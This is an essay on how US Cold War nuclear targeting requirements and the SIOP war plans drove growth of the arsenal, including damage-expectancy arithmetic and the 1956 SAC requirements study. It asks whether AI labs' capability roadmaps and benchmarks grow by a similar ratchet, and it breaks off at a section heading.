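# How nuclear targeting requirements grew, and whether AI capability roadmaps grow the same way

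## Who set nuclear requirements, and why AI labs are compared with them

From the late 1940s until the end of the Cold War, American military commands told their government how many nuclear weapons they needed and of what kinds, in statements formally called requirements. To set a requirement, planners listed the places in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries that should be destroyed in a war, then worked out how many weapons that would take. The lists and the arsenal both grew enormously. The United States had two nuclear weapons at the end of 1945 and more than 31,000 in 1967. Historians disagree about what drove the growth. A similar question arises about the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), which also set goals, buy the equipment to reach them, and then set higher ones.

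In the autumn of 1960 a military staff in Nebraska was finishing SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which was the US plan for nuclear war in fiscal year 1962. At full strength it would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 aiming points, each of which might cover several neighbouring targets. President Dwight Eisenhower, a retired five-star general, heard a report on the plan in late November. He later told his naval aide that the number of targets and the multiple weapons assigned to them "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

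Yet the planners in Nebraska had not disobeyed Eisenhower. After three days of briefings there, his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the staff was following directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which were based on a study the president himself had approved. Kistiakowsky called the plan "the best that could be expected under the circumstances" and advised putting it into effect, but recommended reviewing the directives before the next one. The Navy, which distrusted the planners, had instigated the visit, as one of his companions recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986). Kistiakowsky's finding that the planners were following orders is harder to dismiss because the Navy had good reason to hope he would find misconduct.

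Competent planners doing their assigned jobs produced a plan that President Eisenhower thought excessive, perhaps partly because he and they were measuring it against different purposes. Overkill, a word insiders already used in 1960, means destruction beyond what the stated purpose needs. The study Eisenhower had approved was meant to determine what the United States would have to destroy to prevail in a nuclear war. When he saw the result, he wanted to "get this thing right down to the deterrence", and deterring an attack can take a much smaller force than winning the war that follows. But the difference in purpose can't fully explain the excess, because Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, thought the plan's own objectives could be achieved with far less destruction.

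### Who decided what

NSC 30, a National Security Council paper of 1948, reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president and left the armed forces free to prepare as they judged best. For a long time, presidents said little about how to plan for using them. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), finds no detailed national policy on using nuclear weapons before 1974.

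The Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the service heads under a chairman, chose the kinds of target. They put Soviet cities and industry first, because the few bombs of the 1940s could do the most harm there. In 1949 they added targets whose loss would slow a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and in August 1950 they gave top priority to the Soviet Union's means of delivering atomic bombs. The Chiefs sent their requirements through a liaison committee directly to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for making the weapons. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, added his office to this process, and from then on it issued the formal statement of what the country needed.

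The services under the Chiefs wanted different things. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the long-range bombers and later the land-based missiles, and it calculated its own requirements. Its June 1956 study, which the National Security Archive published in 2015, set out the weapons it would need by 1959 and listed more than 1,100 airfields and more than 1,200 cities from East Germany to China. The Navy had bombers on aircraft carriers and, from 1960, Polaris missiles on submarines. The Army cared most about the battlefield. Army and Navy leaders often complained about the size of SAC's attack, but both services also considered large numbers themselves. In 1956–57, Army leaders contemplated 151,000 nuclear weapons, most of them for tactical use.

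Intelligence agencies supplied the information used to choose targets. One sighting may have raised the priority of the airfield at Bykhov in Belorussia. Western military attachés reported jet bombers there, possibly of a type that Washington feared could reach the United States, and the Central Intelligence Agency circulated the report. Some months later, Bykhov ranked first on SAC's list of airfields. The National Security Archive considers the sighting a likely explanation for the ranking, but no document proves the link.

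By the end of the 1950s, several commands had nuclear weapons aimed at some of the same places. So in August 1960 Eisenhower backed a single planning body, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS), to draw up one target list and one war plan. It worked at SAC's headquarters near Omaha, and SAC's commander was its director. All the services sent officers, but most came from SAC, according to the staff's own histories, cited in William Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). The Joint Chiefs kept the right to approve the plan, but civilians saw little of it. According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), civilians first gained real control over the process in the mid-1980s and reviewed it thoroughly only after the Cold War.

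The SIOP was a war plan that set out what crews would do with existing weapons, while a requirement was a request for weapons that did not yet exist but would be needed years later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President John F. Kennedy, describes the plan as providing for "the optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces". GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a description of the process by Congress's audit agency, calls the relationship between the plan and requirements "indirect" but identifies two links. When SAC projected its future needs, it started from the current plan's targets, added threats it expected to emerge and dropped those it expected to fade. And if the plan's forecast of damage (the next section explains the calculation) fell to a level that planners and officials disliked, they would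 quite likely ask for more or better weapons.

GAO also describes the chain of command in 1991. The president issued broad guidance. The Secretary of Defense turned it into a paper of fourteen pages or slightly more, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs expanded that into an annex of about 250 pages, and the JSTPS picked the targets and assigned the weapons. GAO's auditors never saw the policy documents, so they describe how the process was supposed to work.

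### The arsenal from 1945 to 1991

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the number of U.S. nuclear weapons up to 1961 and the arsenal's combined explosive power for every year, in megatons (one megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). The department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the number of weapons from 1962 onward.

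| Year | Weapons | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1950 | 299 | 10 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 19,055 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 |
| 1974 | 28,537 | 8,325 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 4,743 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 3,796 |

At first, US war plans called for more atomic bombs than the country had. The plan in force in early 1949 required 133, but the stockpile at the end of 1948 was 50. A panel of officers under General H. R. Harmon judged that even a perfect attack on that scale would not make the Soviet Union give up. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic device in August 1949. In January 1950 President Harry Truman approved development of the hydrogen bomb, which American scientists first tested in 1952. President Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953 determined to avoid more costly land wars like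 Korea, and his administration relied on nuclear weapons to do so. The stockpile's steepest growth followed, with a ninefold increase in the six years to 1961.

McNamara's Pentagon slowed the growth. In Rosenberg's account, the Joint Chiefs' 1961 requirements would have doubled the stockpile by the end of the decade. Instead, the stockpile peaked in 1967, declined, rose again in the early 1970s, and then fell slowly until the Cold War ended. McNamara also pressed for a war plan with more choices, and got a partial version, SIOP-63, in August 1962. Presidents from Richard Nixon to Ronald Reagan kept asking for options for smaller strikes. In 1989 a Pentagon team began the first full civilian review of the target list. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in July 1991, and by the end of fiscal year 1992 the stockpile stood at 13,708 warheads. *Status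 of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is updated regularly, puts it at about 3,700 in early 2026.

Different measures of the arsenal give different pictures of its growth. Explosive power peaked in 1960 and fell by almost half in a single year, while the number of weapons was still rising. That number also includes many weapons that were never meant for SAC's target list. SIOP-62 used 3,267 weapons, fewer than one in five of those in stock at the end of 1960. More than 3,500 had been set aside for NATO commanders' war plans as early as 1958, and others were for air defence. The total stopped growing in 1967, but growth in the weapons that the SIOP governed had not ended. By GAO's figures, American missiles and bombers in 1991 could carry 13,326 warheads and bombs, roughly four times what SIOP-62 had used, though the total stockpile was by then smaller than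 in 1961. The comparison is rough, since GAO counted what the forces could carry and some of those weapons would have stayed in reserve.

*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) estimates that the United States produced about 66,500 nuclear weapons in all, more than twice the number it ever held at once. Much of the production replaced older weapons, so the stockpile count doesn't show how many were built.

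### What would make the growth a ratchet

A ratchet is a mechanism that turns in only one direction. Anyone who describes requirements as a ratchet is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Reasons for more raise the goal.
2. The lapse of those reasons does not lower it.
3. What an organization has already built supplies reasons for more.

Growth in requirements proves little by itself. Suppose that 100 enemy airfields justify 200 bombs, and that intelligence then finds 50 more airfields. A sensible planner now asks for 300 bombs, but goes back to 200 if the new airfields turn out to be abandoned. Someone who saw only the rise from 200 to 300 could not tell this planner from one caught in a ratchet. They would also need to see whether the requirement stayed at 300 after the reason for it was gone, and whether people went looking for targets for the 100 spare bombs.

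The American record easily passes the first test, but so would almost any working bureaucracy. After the Joint Chiefs made Soviet atomic delivery the top targeting priority in 1950, planners searched for the bases it depended on and by 1955 had identified about 960 airfields as potential targets. Estimates of the weapons needed rose with the number of targets.

Evidence that a goal outlived its reasons is harder to interpret. In the summer of 1961, new intelligence indicated that Soviet intercontinental forces were much smaller than American officials had believed, yet the American stockpile kept growing for six more years. That growth may suggest that the goal outlived its reasons, but weapons take years to order and build, so some of the later arrivals may reflect decisions made before the new intelligence. The Soviet Union also added to its forces through the 1960s, which gave planners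 new reasons as the old ones lapsed. A fair test has to track what the commands asked for and why, and treat the size of the stockpile as a delayed and partial sign of those requests.

Weapons could create reasons for more weapons in at least two ways. Planners who already have bombs may look for targets to assign them to, or the rival may respond by building missiles, each of which becomes a new target. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, argues that the second loop was unavoidable under counterforce, the practice of aiming at the enemy's military forces and above all its nuclear ones, because more weapons meant more targets, which called for more weapons. But a Soviet missile was a real threat whoever had prompted it, and Kaplan's loop counts as a ratchet only if the Soviet leadership was building at least partly in response to American forces.

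### Frontier labs, roadmaps and benchmarks

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies that build the most capable general AI models, which can write, reason, program and carry out tasks across many fields. A lab may remind someone of SAC because it both decides how capable its next system should be and builds that system, and it stands to gain money, staff and standing by making the system more capable. Each lab also watches its rivals, much as the Air Force watched both the Soviet Union and the Navy. But a lab has paying customers and investors, who can stop buying or investing. SAC answered to Congress and the president, who found it hard to judge what they were buying when the war plan was secret.

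AI labs plan with capability roadmaps, which set dated goals for what their systems should be able to do and estimate the computing power needed. A roadmap is the closest equivalent to a military requirement because both start with a task and work out how much hardware it needs. Both also involve long lead times. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a lab must commit money before it knows whether the goal will still make sense, and a finished data centre that stands idle is expensive and embarrassing. The hardware might therefore start to justify the goals. But a company that misses its revenue forecast could also cancel its next data centre and trim the roadmap, which would be impossible if the goals could only grow.

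The counterpart of the target list would be the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. When the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated. It no longer distinguishes the best models from the merely good ones, so researchers write a harder one. Benchmarks and target lists both turn a loose purpose (useful machines, a deterred enemy) into items that people can count, and there always seem to be more items to add. But a new benchmark doesn't oblige anyone to build anything, while a new target on the JSTPS's list was something for a weapon to destroy. A benchmark works like a target list only if labs treat the score as a goal in its own right and buy computing power to reach it.

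## How a list of targets became a number of weapons

Planners used much the same procedure in 1960 and 1991 to calculate how many weapons a list of targets required. The number depended as much on how sure they wanted to be of destroying each target as on the list itself. Changing the required probability of destruction could halve or double the number of weapons needed for the same targets.

### From guidance to ground zeros

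Study No. 2009, which Eisenhower approved in February 1960, compared possible sets of targets. He accepted its proposal to attack a mix of military sites and cities, with at least a 75% chance that a weapon would reach the release point for each target. The Joint Chiefs wrote this into a targeting policy that August and added damage criteria, which set the damage required for each kind of target and the probability of achieving it. Government censors removed the figures from an early draft, but the National Security Archive reconstructs them as a 90% probability in each case: severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to control centres, and destruction of half the floor space of industrial targets.

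The president's guidance in 1991 was a directive that Ronald Reagan had issued ten years earlier and George H. W. Bush had reaffirmed. It called for a range of attack options. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense's paper explained the purpose of each type of attack and set limits on things like harm to surrounding areas, which could keep an important installation out of a particular option. The damage criteria were in the chairman's long annex, two levels below the president's directive.

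In 1960 the planning staff narrowed the Bombing Encyclopedia, a catalogue of more than 80,000 potential targets, to 3,729 installations that it considered essential to attack, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy. (Rosenberg's count is lower, at about 2,600.) For the next plan, SIOP-63, the staff started from a shorter inventory of about 12,000 installations, picked out those of strategic importance and scored each one for its relative worth. The categories were broad, and in GAO's description they include missile silos and command posts, but also barracks, supply depots, refineries, steelworks and power stations.

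The staff grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and looked for the smallest number of aiming points, called desired ground zeros, that would meet the damage criteria. In a city, an island might contain a munitions factory, a steelworks and a railway yard, as Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) explains. Grouping reduced SIOP-62's 3,729 installations to 1,060 ground zeros, with about three and a half installations for each. A large city could still contain many ground zeros. Under the criteria for SIOP-63, planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow, according to Burr.

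### Assigning the weapons and timing the strikes

One division of the staff drew up the ground zeros and tried out a weapon on each on paper. Another then matched the ground zeros with real bombers and missiles. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes the work for a single flight. The planner picked an aircraft and a ground zero, studied the enemy defences, sketched a route, and lowered his estimate of the aircraft's chance of success for everything that might go wrong. If the estimate was too low, he tried to improve the route, and if that failed, he tried a different aircraft.

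Planners kept adding weapons to a ground zero until they had the assurance of destruction they wanted. They also mixed bombers and missiles from different bases, a practice called cross-targeting, so that one failure would be less likely to spare the target. The staff's ground rules, circulated to the Chiefs in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS* (Blouin and Ingelido, 1960), called for realistic probabilities and allowed only as many weapons as the desired level of destruction required. The limit on weapons therefore depended on how much destruction the planners had to achieve.

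Planners then scheduled the strikes. Bombers had to arrive far enough apart in time or distance to avoid flying into one another's explosions. Early strikes would hit air defences near the border so that later aircraft could fly through the gap and bomb targets further inland. Some weapons were therefore included mainly to help others get through. In the spring of 1961, the alert force, which consisted of the bombers and missiles ready for immediate launch, had 725 ground zeros, of which 41 were air defences. The planners produced a strike timing sheet for each bomber or missile. SAC had won the job of planning partly because of its computers, but a Navy inquiry in October 1960 concluded that they did less than 5% of the targeting work, with staff doing the rest by hand.

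### Damage expectancy

When the weapons had been matched to their targets, analysts estimated what the attack would do. Their main measure was damage expectancy, the probability that a target suffers the specified damage:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The probability of arrival is the chance that a weapon survives an enemy attack before launch, works properly, and gets past the defences. The probability of damage depends on the weapon's explosive power, accuracy and height of burst, and on the target's size, hardness (its resistance to blast) and distance from the aiming point.

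Multiplying several high probabilities can give a much lower one. Suppose a missile has a 90% chance of surviving until launch, an 85% chance of working and an 80% chance of getting past the defences. Its probability of arrival is about 61%. If it then has an 80% chance of doing the required damage, its damage expectancy is about 49%.

A planner who wants better odds can send more weapons. If each weapon succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent weapons all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a damage level D, the planner has to bring that chance of total failure down to 1 − D. Taking logarithms gives the number of weapons:

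n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance that one weapon succeeds | Weapons for 70% | Weapons for 90% | Weapons for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4 | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Better weapons reduce every number in the table, but the proportions within each row stay the same. Lowering the required chance of success from 90% to 70% cuts the number of weapons to 52% of what it was. Raising it from 90% to 99% exactly doubles the number, because a 1% chance of failure is a 10% chance multiplied by itself. These ratios do not depend on p because it appears only in the denominator of the formula, so it cancels when the number of weapons for one level is divided by the number for another.

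McNamara heard this result in February 1961, two weeks into his job, when he visited the planners in Nebraska. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told him that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90% to 70% would halve the force and raising it to 99% would double it. York's rule follows from assuming that each weapon succeeds or fails independently. The ratios are slightly less exact in practice because planners can only assign whole weapons. If each weapon has a 50% chance of severely damaging its target, reaching 70%, 90% and 99% takes 2, 4 and 7 weapons.

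Doubling the number of weapons adds little destruction. Against 100 targets, with p again at 50%, the first 332 weapons would destroy about 90 and the next 332 about nine more. Later that year, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* made a similar argument against the larger forces that the Air Force and Navy had proposed. By McNamara's middle estimate for 1965, either their 4,050 alert weapons or the 3,440 he recommended would destroy 80% of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities. The larger force would destroy 19% of hardened missile sites, compared with 16% for his. He judged the difference not worth $10 billion over five years. But his table shows a much larger difference for unprotected intercontinental missile sites, of which the services' force would destroy 88% and his only 45%.

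Lowering the criterion from 90% to 70% would save as many weapons as raising it from 70% to 90% would add, so the formula itself does not favour growth. If requirements tended to rise and not fall, the cause would have to be the way people chose the criterion. The Joint Chiefs' guidance for SIOP-63 set a goal of 90% against the main nuclear targets, but planners could accept less if they were short of forces and aim higher against certain targets if they had forces to spare. GAO found that by 1991 no attack option had to reach a particular overall damage expectancy, although the guidance still specified damage levels for targets.

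### Assurance of delivery

SIOP-62 also set a second threshold, a minimum of 75% for assurance of delivery. This is the probability that the weapons needed for a target reach their release point, whatever damage they do afterwards. The same formula applies, with p now standing for one weapon's chance of arriving. The finished plan averaged 85%.

If all the weapons were alike, reaching 85% would take about 1.4 times as many as reaching 75%. Some of that excess was probably unavoidable. If each bomber has a 60% chance of arriving, one is too few to meet a 75% minimum, and two give an 84% chance that at least one arrives, so a planner who followed the rule exactly would still exceed the minimum.

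Rounding cannot explain the highest figures. According to a Navy message from November 1960, 202 ground zeros were to have a 97% chance of at least one weapon arriving, which takes 2.5 times as many weapons as the Chiefs' minimum of 75%. If each weapon has a 50% chance of arriving, 97% requires five weapons per ground zero and 75% requires two. The planners later reduced the 97% group to seven, according to research by Kaplan that the National Security Archive cites, but 215 other targets were to have 95%, which still takes 2.2 times as many weapons as 75%.

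The two thresholds also compounded each other, as a Navy planner complained while seeking the Army's support (Blackburn (1960), in *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*). If a weapon has a 60% chance of arriving and, once there, an 80% chance of destroying its target, a planner who wants a 90% chance of destruction needs four weapons. With separate thresholds for arrival and destruction, the planner needs seven, because two weapons must arrive to give a 90% chance of destruction, and it takes seven to be 97% sure that at least two arrive. Seven weapons give an overall chance of destruction of about 99%, a figure that appears in neither instruction.

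The targeting policy lent itself to this two-step reasoning because it applied the assurance figure to the weapons required for the specified damage. It is less clear how often planners reasoned this way. The Joint Chiefs' briefing to Kennedy refers to delivering at least one weapon to each target, which is a less demanding requirement.

### How cautious margins multiply

Several offices supplied the numbers used to calculate damage expectancy. In 1991 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated how hard the targets were, the Defense Nuclear Agency described the effects of the weapons, the Energy Department's laboratories projected their explosive power, and the military commands supplied figures for reliability and for survival before launch. GAO reports that the people making these estimates tended to be conservative because they wanted to be sure the attack would achieve its objectives.

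Each office could be sensibly cautious and the total could still be far too high. Suppose a weapon has an 80% chance of success, and five offices each lower their part of the estimate by a tenth. The planner then receives an estimate of 47%. For a 90% chance of destroying the target, he asks for 3.6 weapons when 1.4 would have been enough, even though none of the five offices asked for extra weapons.

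The preparation of SIOP-63 shows what such margins looked like. SIOP-62 had assumed that a bomber would lose 1% of its chance of success for every 100 nautical miles flown through unknown defences, and another 1% for every 100 flown at low level, where it might hit something. It had also assumed that 5% of bombs would fail to explode. For a flight of 1,000 nautical miles through unknown defences, half of it at low level, the three allowances leave an 81% chance of success. Other officers wanted to drop the two flight allowances and count 2% of bombs as duds, which would leave 98%.

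General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, made the decision. He halved the allowance for unknown defences, dropped the one for low-level flight and kept the 5% for duds, which leaves about 90%. He also rejected his own command's proposal to count 5% of missile warheads as duds and accepted 2.7%. Power therefore reduced at least some margins from one plan to the next, even though his command stood to gain from large ones. He kept another disputed allowance, for bad weather and darkness, because he thought it better to err towards pessimism.

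McNamara's memorandum best shows how much the choice of assumptions could matter. Of the 3,440 alert weapons he recommended for 1965, he expected 2,482 to reach their targets under optimistic assumptions, 1,107 under middling ones, and 399 if every factor turned out badly. He called the last case relatively improbable. At that worst-case rate of loss, a planner who insisted on delivering 1,107 weapons would need about 9,500 on alert.

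Margins could also change without any Soviet action. GAO found that estimates of the hardness of some Soviet targets had changed several times, and that only one change resulted from Soviet work to strengthen the targets. The others came from tests, computer models and new intelligence. A higher estimate of hardness lowers damage expectancy and so could raise requirements.

### Three weapons for Nagasaki

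During the February 1961 visit, McNamara asked how many weapons the staff's criteria would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three 80-kiloton weapons (a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT). A single bomb of about 22 kilotons had destroyed Nagasaki in 1945, so the plan would have used eleven times as much explosive power. York thought the true figure would be a megaton, or 45 times as much. Blackburn estimated 300 to 500 kilotons for the damage that roughly 20 kilotons had done at Hiroshima. These figures differ too much for any one of them to be relied on, but all are more than ten times the yield used in 1945.

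The comparison is a little unfair to the planners, because the 1961 figure had to allow for bombs that would not reach their targets, while the 1945 figure describes one that did. Three weapons give a 90% chance of at least one success if each succeeds slightly more than half the time, so the factor of three could be entirely an allowance for failures. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from the explosive power of each bomb. It overstates the difference in damage, because the area a blast flattens grows more slowly than its power. An 80-kiloton bomb would flatten about 2.4 times as much area as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Some of the difference in power may also reflect which bombs the commands had available.

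McNamara noticed that if planners aimed four weapons at a ground zero to be sure of one, several would probably arrive, and he thought the resulting fallout could be "fantastic". If each weapon had an even chance of arriving, two would arrive on average, and the chance of two or more would be 69%.

The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, tested whether the plan went beyond its instructions. It estimated the damage that one large and one small weapon would do to an industrial plant and concluded that the alert force was "meeting but not excessively meeting" the specified level. This is decent evidence that planners had chosen suitable weapons for the standard they were given. It is weaker evidence about whether the total number of weapons was appropriate, because the plan often sent several to one target. The test did not address whether the standard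 itself was sensible.

### Twenty warheads for eight aiming points

Thirty years later, SAC's 1991 Phoenix Study summed up the command's experience in a rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every eight targets, or two and a half for each aiming point. SIOP-62 had used about three. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001) describes the study from a partly declassified copy. At two and a half warheads each, the 6,000 warheads allowed under the arms treaty signed that year would cover 2,400 aiming points.

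The reasons for sending extra weapons had changed. Accuracy had improved so much that the study treated the probability of damage as close to certain: "if any weapon arrives, it will accomplish the task required". The whole allowance of two and a half warheads was therefore for weapons that might not arrive because of breakdowns, destruction before launch, defences or bad weather. If each warhead had a 60% chance of arriving, two and a half would give 90% assurance, and if each had an 80% chance, they would give 98%. The actual figures varied by weapon, and the study rated bombers three times as vulnerable as ballistic missiles. Some special targets were to receive more than one warhead even after allowing for losses.

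### Shared failures and near misses

The formula for adding weapons assumes that they fail independently, but real weapons often fail together. In 1990, for example, the Air Force took every Short-Range Attack Missile off its alert bombers because of doubts about the safety of the ageing warheads. If there is a 10% chance that a shared fault will stop all the weapons aimed at a target, adding weapons cannot raise the chance of success above 90%. A planner who assumed independence would keep adding them and wrongly believe that the chance of success had reached 97%.

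Cross-targeting was a sensible answer to this problem, since a bomber and a missile from different bases share fewer faults than two bombers from the same one. But planners again assumed that failures were independent when they accounted for weather in SIOP-62. Over a fifth of the force could not bomb reliably in darkness or bad weather. According to the Strategic Air Command history, planners averaged such an aircraft's chances of success in good and prohibitive conditions. If those chances are 80% and zero, the average is 40%, and the formula calls for five aircraft to reach 90%. On a clear day two would be enough, and on a night of bad weather all five would fail.

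Shared failures make an attack less certain than the calculation suggests, but the calculation also omits effects that make the attack more destructive. SIOP-62 counted no damage from a weapon that missed its target, even though the weapon would still explode elsewhere. Planners counted damage from blast but not from fire or radiation. They also gave little weight to overlap between explosions at neighbouring ground zeros, so a target could suffer heavy damage from a weapon aimed at something else and still be assigned its full number of weapons.

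The calculation also left out partial damage. GAO explains that a damage expectancy of 60% means a 60% chance of reaching the specified level of damage, and that the remaining 40% covers everything from no damage to damage just short of that level. If the criterion is the loss of half a factory's floor space, a factory that loses 45% counts the same as one that loses none.

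## The view that the planning process itself drove the growth

The classic argument that the planning process itself drove the growth of the arsenal is Rosenberg's "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), an article in the journal *International Security*. It draws on the papers of Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the US Navy while the planners in Nebraska were writing SIOP-62. The Navy opened the papers in the summer of 1981, and Rosenberg and Kaplan, both graduate students at the time, went through them before the Navy closed them again. Copying was tightly restricted, so they had to rely on their notes.

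As the National Security Archive summarises the article, intelligence officers kept finding targets, SAC turned the targets into demands for weapons, and SAC had become too powerful and independent for the other services or the president to restrain. Rosenberg wrote that Eisenhower had wanted a way to control nuclear planning and realised that the SIOP might instead be "an engine generating escalating force requirements". In this account, requirements grow even when every office does its job and nobody lies or disobeys orders.

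### How a longer list became a larger demand

The Soviet Union had a limited number of large cities, and they were easier to count than its airfields. After the Joint Chiefs gave first priority to Soviet atomic delivery forces in August 1950, the length of the target list depended on how many bases American intelligence could find, and intelligence kept improving. An officer could add a runway as soon as he learned of it, but to remove one he had to be confident that no bomber would use it in a war, which is much harder to establish.

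SAC's way of fighting then made every entry on the list urgent. In the summer of 1950 it had only 264 bombers that could carry atomic weapons and knew little about the Soviet Union, so it planned to strike all its targets at once and overwhelm the defences. This required weapons for every target before the war began, whereas a commander who attacked in stages could stop when he had done enough. The Joint Chiefs' ranking of targets therefore hardly mattered. Rosenberg's 1994 essay for the Naval Historical Center recounts that SAC kept this approach after 1955, when it had about 1,200 bombers with trained crews. The shortage of bombers was over, but SAC had a newer reason for speed, because any Soviet nuclear bombers it left until later might already have taken off.

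Outsiders had trouble challenging the numbers this process produced. The officers who created the SIOP invented a special classification for it, Extremely Sensitive Information. In August 1961 the planners received the results of the Navy's own simulation of SIOP-62. General Power, who directed both the planning staff and SAC, thought the Navy's assumptions were unrealistic. He also complained that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised the plan, which the Navy denied. According to the Strategic Air Command history, he stopped his own staff's manual war games, had them destroy the material, and asked the Joint Chiefs to halt other commands' games involving SAC's forces. The Chiefs barred civilian contractors from games of current plans but let commanders continue to evaluate the parts that directly concerned them. The Navy was therefore able to check the planners'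 numbers, but it could not make Power change them.

### The requirements study of 1956

The fullest surviving example of planners deriving weapons requirements from a target list is Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956), which runs to more than 800 pages. In February 1956 the Joint Chiefs told the commands to work out how many nuclear weapons they would need three years later and to compare their lists to limit duplication. According to the National Security Archive's *Key Documents on Nuclear Weapons Policy, 1945-1990*, eight other commands, from Alaska to the Caribbean, submitted their own studies, all of which remain secret.

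A requirements study was a forecast of need, separate from SAC's war plans, and it could include targets that SAC had not yet located. One list, which SAC drew up on the assumption that it could have as many weapons as it wanted, had 3,400 ground zeros. SAC called 2,345 of them actual. It also wanted weapons for the other 1,055, almost a third of the list, which rested on "projected intelligence". Some of these were sites that analysts expected to exist by 1959, and others already existed but SAC didn't know exactly where.

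For its second list, SAC assumed a fixed supply of 69 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or its equivalent. SAC calculated that with this supply it could be sure of destroying only 1,209 ground zeros, or 36% of the first list, even if it lost none of its bases.

There is a decent case for requesting weapons to use against undiscovered targets. Weapons take years to build, and a planner who waited to find each Soviet missile site before ordering a warhead for it would always be late. SAC could also point to intelligence to support its forecast, noting that its list was within the bounds of an estimate that projected 5,975 targets in 4,500 areas for 1959. The danger is that weapons could be ordered or built for sites that never appeared, and someone would then have to cancel the order or find another use for the weapons.

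SAC also defined its main task broadly. It first had to destroy Soviet "air power", which it defined to include bomber and fighter bases, missile sites, headquarters and nuclear stores, but also aircraft factories, the atomic industry and fuel depots. Moscow had 12 airbases, none of them among the 400 most important on the list. It also had seven air force storage areas, six aircraft engine works and 16 fuel stores and refineries, all of which counted as air power. Once SAC had won the air battle, it would begin the "systematic destruction" of whatever else supported the Soviet bloc's ability to make war, in more than 1,200 cities. Moscow's entry included a penicillin factory. Every city's entry included "population" as a kind of target, which the study did not explain.

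The National Security Archive reports 179 ground zeros in Moscow and 145 in Leningrad, but these are probably counts of installations, since its account elsewhere gives Moscow about 180 installations. SAC generally gave each airfield one ground zero, so the 1,100 or more airfields would have taken up nearly half of the 2,345 actual ground zeros. That leaves about one for each city on the list, which would be too few if Moscow and Leningrad had 324 between them. Moscow's entry also begins with seven sets of figures that are probably map coordinates for ground zeros, the first near Red Square. SAC may have meant to destroy the 179 installations with weapons aimed at about seven points.

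SAC wanted a 90% chance of collapsing every above-ground building at air power targets, and craters in the runways if the fuses allowed it. It accepted a 75% chance of damage to an individual target if the group around it averaged 90%, and the standard in Eastern Europe was 50% to 70%. SAC argued that the air battle would be over too quickly for anyone to inspect the damage and attack again, so the first strike had to include enough weapons to make destruction nearly certain. Exploding the bombs at ground level would spread fallout over friendly countries. The planners said they had weighed this, and ranked winning the air battle above "all other considerations".

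SAC also asked for a 60-megaton bomb, on top of everything in the unrestricted list. It gave the bomb no target in the study because the Joint Chiefs' instructions allowed only certain types of weapon. It considered the bomb essential as a deterrent, and as a way to achieve significant results if a surprise attack left SAC with few aircraft. SAC's requests were not always granted. It never got the 60-megaton bomb, and the largest bomb the United States ever stocked had a yield of 25 megatons.

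The study does not fully support the view that SAC's calculations drove production, because other commands contributed to any inflation in the requirements. SAC gave weapons to some low-priority targets only because other commands wanted them hit, and all the commands agreed to aim at some important airfields twice.

The Joint Chiefs owed the Atomic Energy Commission guidance on weapons production by 1 July 1956. When the commands asked for more time to finish their studies, one senior officer objected that the guidance would be late. The Air Force's chief of staff replied that the guidance didn't need information from the studies, and the Chiefs agreed and gave the commands another month. The 1956 numbers therefore probably didn't drive that year's production guidance, since the Chiefs were willing to write it without them. The Chiefs may still have used the new numbers the following year,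 or relied on earlier requirements from a less detailed study the commands had done for 1958.

### The study that chose an optimum mix

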